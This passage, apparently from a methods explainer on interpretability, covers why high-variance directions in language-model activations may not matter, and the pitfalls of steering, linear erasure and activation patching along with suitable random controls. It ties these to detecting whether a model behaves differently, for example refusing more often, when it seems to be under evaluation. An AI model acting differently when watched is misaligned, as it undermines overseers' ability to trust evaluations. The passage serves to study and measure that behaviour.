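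A large share also protects a feature against noise. In the example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the activations reverses A about 0.1% of the time and B about 16% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that features may differ in robustness for this reason, but they did not test this with noise. They did test the effect on later learning by training new classifiers on the trained networks' activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

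Homomorphic encryption is the most extreme example of a system using a concept without plainly representing it. A computer performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. Each intermediate result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives what the ordinary calculation would have produced at that step. The 2025 follow-up uses this to show that a system can compute with a concept that has no straightforward representation. Measuring the concept's share of the variance or training a linear probe would reveal nothing, even though the concept determined the output. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows that this kind of system is possible but probably doesn't describe language models. That slowness may help explain why learned representations are usually simpler.

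Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that analysing representations is useless. The easy feature did affect behaviour, and networks trained on both features looked like networks trained only on the easy one because they shared a computation. But the bias makes complete understanding harder, since a researcher who doesn't know to look for a weak feature can miss it. Causal tests do not remove this problem, because researchers usually choose what to test with PCA, regression or clustering. A strong push along one direction can also override other features that normally contribute, making the tested feature look like the only cause.

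### Variance and next-token prediction

Language models can have the same gap on a larger scale. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured it in six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. At the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the variance. On a sample passage, replacing the variation along them with its average did no harm to the model's predictions. Keeping only the top 32 components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

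Quemy also pushed the final activation vector in different directions, always by 5% of the median vector length, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed in nats (a unit of information).

| Directions | Average change in next-token probabilities |
|---|---|
| Eight with the most variance | 0.12 nats |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 nats |
| Eight to which the probabilities are most sensitive | 6.0 nats |

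The low figure for the high-variance directions doesn't rule out that natural variation along them mattered, because a push of fixed length is small compared with how widely the activations already vary there. The removal test is stronger evidence that this variation didn't matter, because it removed all of it along the two highest-variance directions.

The result does not hold for every model. Pythia and Qwen models spread their final-layer variance over many more directions. Keeping the 32 directions with the most variance worked about as well as keeping the 32 with the most effect on the output scores (perplexities of 276 and 285 in Pythia-70m, 183 and 189 in Qwen2.5-0.5B). At GPT-2's middle layer, choosing 64 directions by variance worked better than choosing them by effect on the output scores, with a perplexity of 130 against 264. Effect on the output scores is a poor criterion there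 because several more layers process the vector first. All six models needed 70% to 90% of their final-layer dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar failure earlier in GPT-2. Keeping only the eight directions with the most variance, which together hold about 95% of it, gave a perplexity of 3,441. The paper defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, as in the formula above. It concludes that importance is spread broadly, but it also reports that sensitivity is about equal across GPT-2's 768 dimensions, which would make importance as concentrated as variance. Quemy's pushes suggest that sensitivity is far from equal, at least at the final layer.

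The same paper finds only 4% overlap in Mistral between the 128 directions with the most variance and the 128 that best link a middle layer to the last one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%. Variance is therefore almost no help in identifying which directions matter in this comparison, but the overlap is not below chance, so the model does not seem to separate the two sets.

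The same caution applies to a result in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, August 2026). In ten instruction-tuned models, the prediction direction, which is the output vector of the token a model currently ranks first, was nearly perpendicular to the main variance axes.

| Prompts | Average angle over all layers | Angle at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
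| 224 versions of 14 short-answer questions | 83.8° | about 73° |
| 96 story openings | 86.7° | about 82° |
| 84 prompts in several languages, code, mathematics and other styles | 85.8° | about 81° |

Guda argues that models turn most of their variation away from the prediction direction so that it doesn't disturb the choice of token. The angles are weak evidence for this because their averages over all layers are close to what chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is on average about 89 degrees from any single axis and about 84 degrees from the space spanned by 50 axes. The angles are smaller at the final layer, which suggests some alignment with the variance axes rather than avoidance. The finding does support the narrower conclusion that the main variance axes are a poor guide to the token a model is about to predict.

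Guda's interventions show that both high-variance and low-variance directions affect behaviour. Scrambling the thousands of directions outside the main axes at one early layer changed the next-token probabilities by 2.85 nats, compared with 0.05 nats for rotating the handful of directions with the most variance. The larger change is the combined effect of many directions, though, and each high-variance direction had more effect than each low-variance one.

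### Adding a direction

The most common intervention for testing whether a model uses a concept is steering:

1. Subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

Lu and colleagues steered models along the Assistant Axis in this way. If the output changes as expected, later layers can respond to the direction. They don't necessarily do so in ordinary use, because the push may create activations that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that three popular methods, including one that uses differences between averages, moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the behaviour changed as intended.

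A steering vector also includes the effect of any confound in the data. In the invented data set, context and format correlate at 0.6, so the difference between the average evaluation prompt and the average deployment prompt contains 60% of the shift that format causes. Context's unique share is 1% and format's is 9%, so if the two effects are additive, format's part of the steering vector is 1.8 times as long as context's. Any change in behaviour from steering could then be entirely a response to format. Computing the difference separately for multiple-choice and free-form prompts, then averaging the two differences, removes format's part.

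### Removing a direction

Linear erasure tests whether the model needs a direction. If u is a vector of length 1 along the line between the two group averages, and m is the overall mean, the researcher replaces each activation vector x with

x − [u · (x − m)]u.

Every input now has the average value along u. The two groups also have the same average, so by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear predictor at that layer can do better than a constant guess. Subtracting the mean along u as well would shift every input and could cause damage unrelated to the concept.

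If the model's behaviour stays the same after an intervention, the model may still be using a copy of the information held elsewhere, as with amnesic probing, or later layers may have repaired the damage. Guda found evidence of repair after rotating the main variance directions at one early layer. The rotation turned the part of the activation vector along those directions by about 102 degrees on average, but by the second-to-last layer that part was within 2 degrees of its normal orientation in all seven models that use every parameter for each token. Rotating the directions at a later layer and at every generated token left less opportunity for repair and changed the first generated token in 64% of cases.

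A change in behaviour after erasure can also mislead, because erasure removes everything along u. In the invented data set, a third of the variance along the context direction comes from differences among prompts with the same context label, and the model might be using those differences.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces activations with ones from a real input, so it seems safer than adding an arbitrary vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with two sentences about landmarks:

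1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activations at that component.
3. Check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

If it does, the component probably carries information about the landmark's location. To test a single direction v of length 1, the researcher swaps only the part of the activations along v. With x₁ as the stored vector and x₂ as the vector it partly replaces,

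patched vector = x₂ + [v · (x₁ − x₂)]v.

This smaller swap can create an effect that the full swap does not have. Suppose the activations have two entries. The first differs between the inputs but does not affect any later layer. The second could change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−1, 0), and let v point halfway between the two directions, so v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v · (x₁ − x₂) = √2, and the patched vector is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The patch changes the output by setting the second entry to 1, which activates a pathway that neither input uses. Swapping the whole vector would have left that entry at zero and the output unchanged.

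A concept that dominates the variance without affecting the output is particularly likely to cause this illusion. If the inputs differed ten times as much in the first entry, the same patch would change the second entry ten times as much.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a language model completes a sentence with one of two names. According to the summary in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it slightly, by 8%.

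Comparing a direction with the whole vector is therefore a useful check. Another check is to remove the part of v that later layers cannot respond to and patch along what remains. In the two-entry example, only the second entry remains, and it is the same for both inputs, so the effect disappears. Checking only for unusually long vectors would not help, because the patched vector (0, 1) is as long as the originals.

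However, a larger effect from the direction than from the whole vector does not prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than whole-vector patching. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, and argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the problem than patching inside feed-forward blocks.

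*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a wider problem with interventions that move activations off their natural distribution. The change is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but pernicious if it produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions work through the model's own mechanism.

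### Random directions matched for size

Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output, so each of these tests needs a control. The simplest control is to move each input's activations in a random direction, by the same distance as the real intervention moves them. Repeating this with many random directions gives a null distribution for the effect.

Erasing the same number of random directions is not a sufficient control, because it can remove much less variance. In the invented data set, erasing the context direction removes 9% of the total variance, while erasing one random direction out of 4,096 removes about 0.024%, roughly 370 times less. The random erasure would look harmless mainly because it changed so little.

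Guda's main control compares changes of different sizes. Rotating 12 high-variance directions at every generated token left only 1.7% of the outputs equivalent to the original, compared with 67.2% for 12 random directions. But the activations are much larger along the high-variance directions, so rotating those also moves the activation vector much further. The contrast shows that these directions matter in ordinary operation, but not how much they matter for a change of a given size. The random rotations also had some effect, since 29.2% of them changed the content of the response while keeping its general form.

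Even when their size is right, random directions are a limited control because, unlike differences between group averages, they mostly point where the activations vary little. A stricter control uses the difference between the averages of two randomly chosen groups of prompts, scaled to the same length. The researcher should also test the directions of rival concepts. In the invented data set, if erasing format changed the model's behaviour on evaluation prompts as much as erasing context did, the result would not be evidence that the model was responding to the evaluation itself.

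A good outcome to measure is one that the concept should change in a known direction, such as how often the model refuses a request when it appears to be under evaluation. The researcher can then compare the size and direction of the effect with those from the controls. Perplexity is a worse choice because it rises after almost any damage, so it can't distinguish the concept's effect from general disruption.
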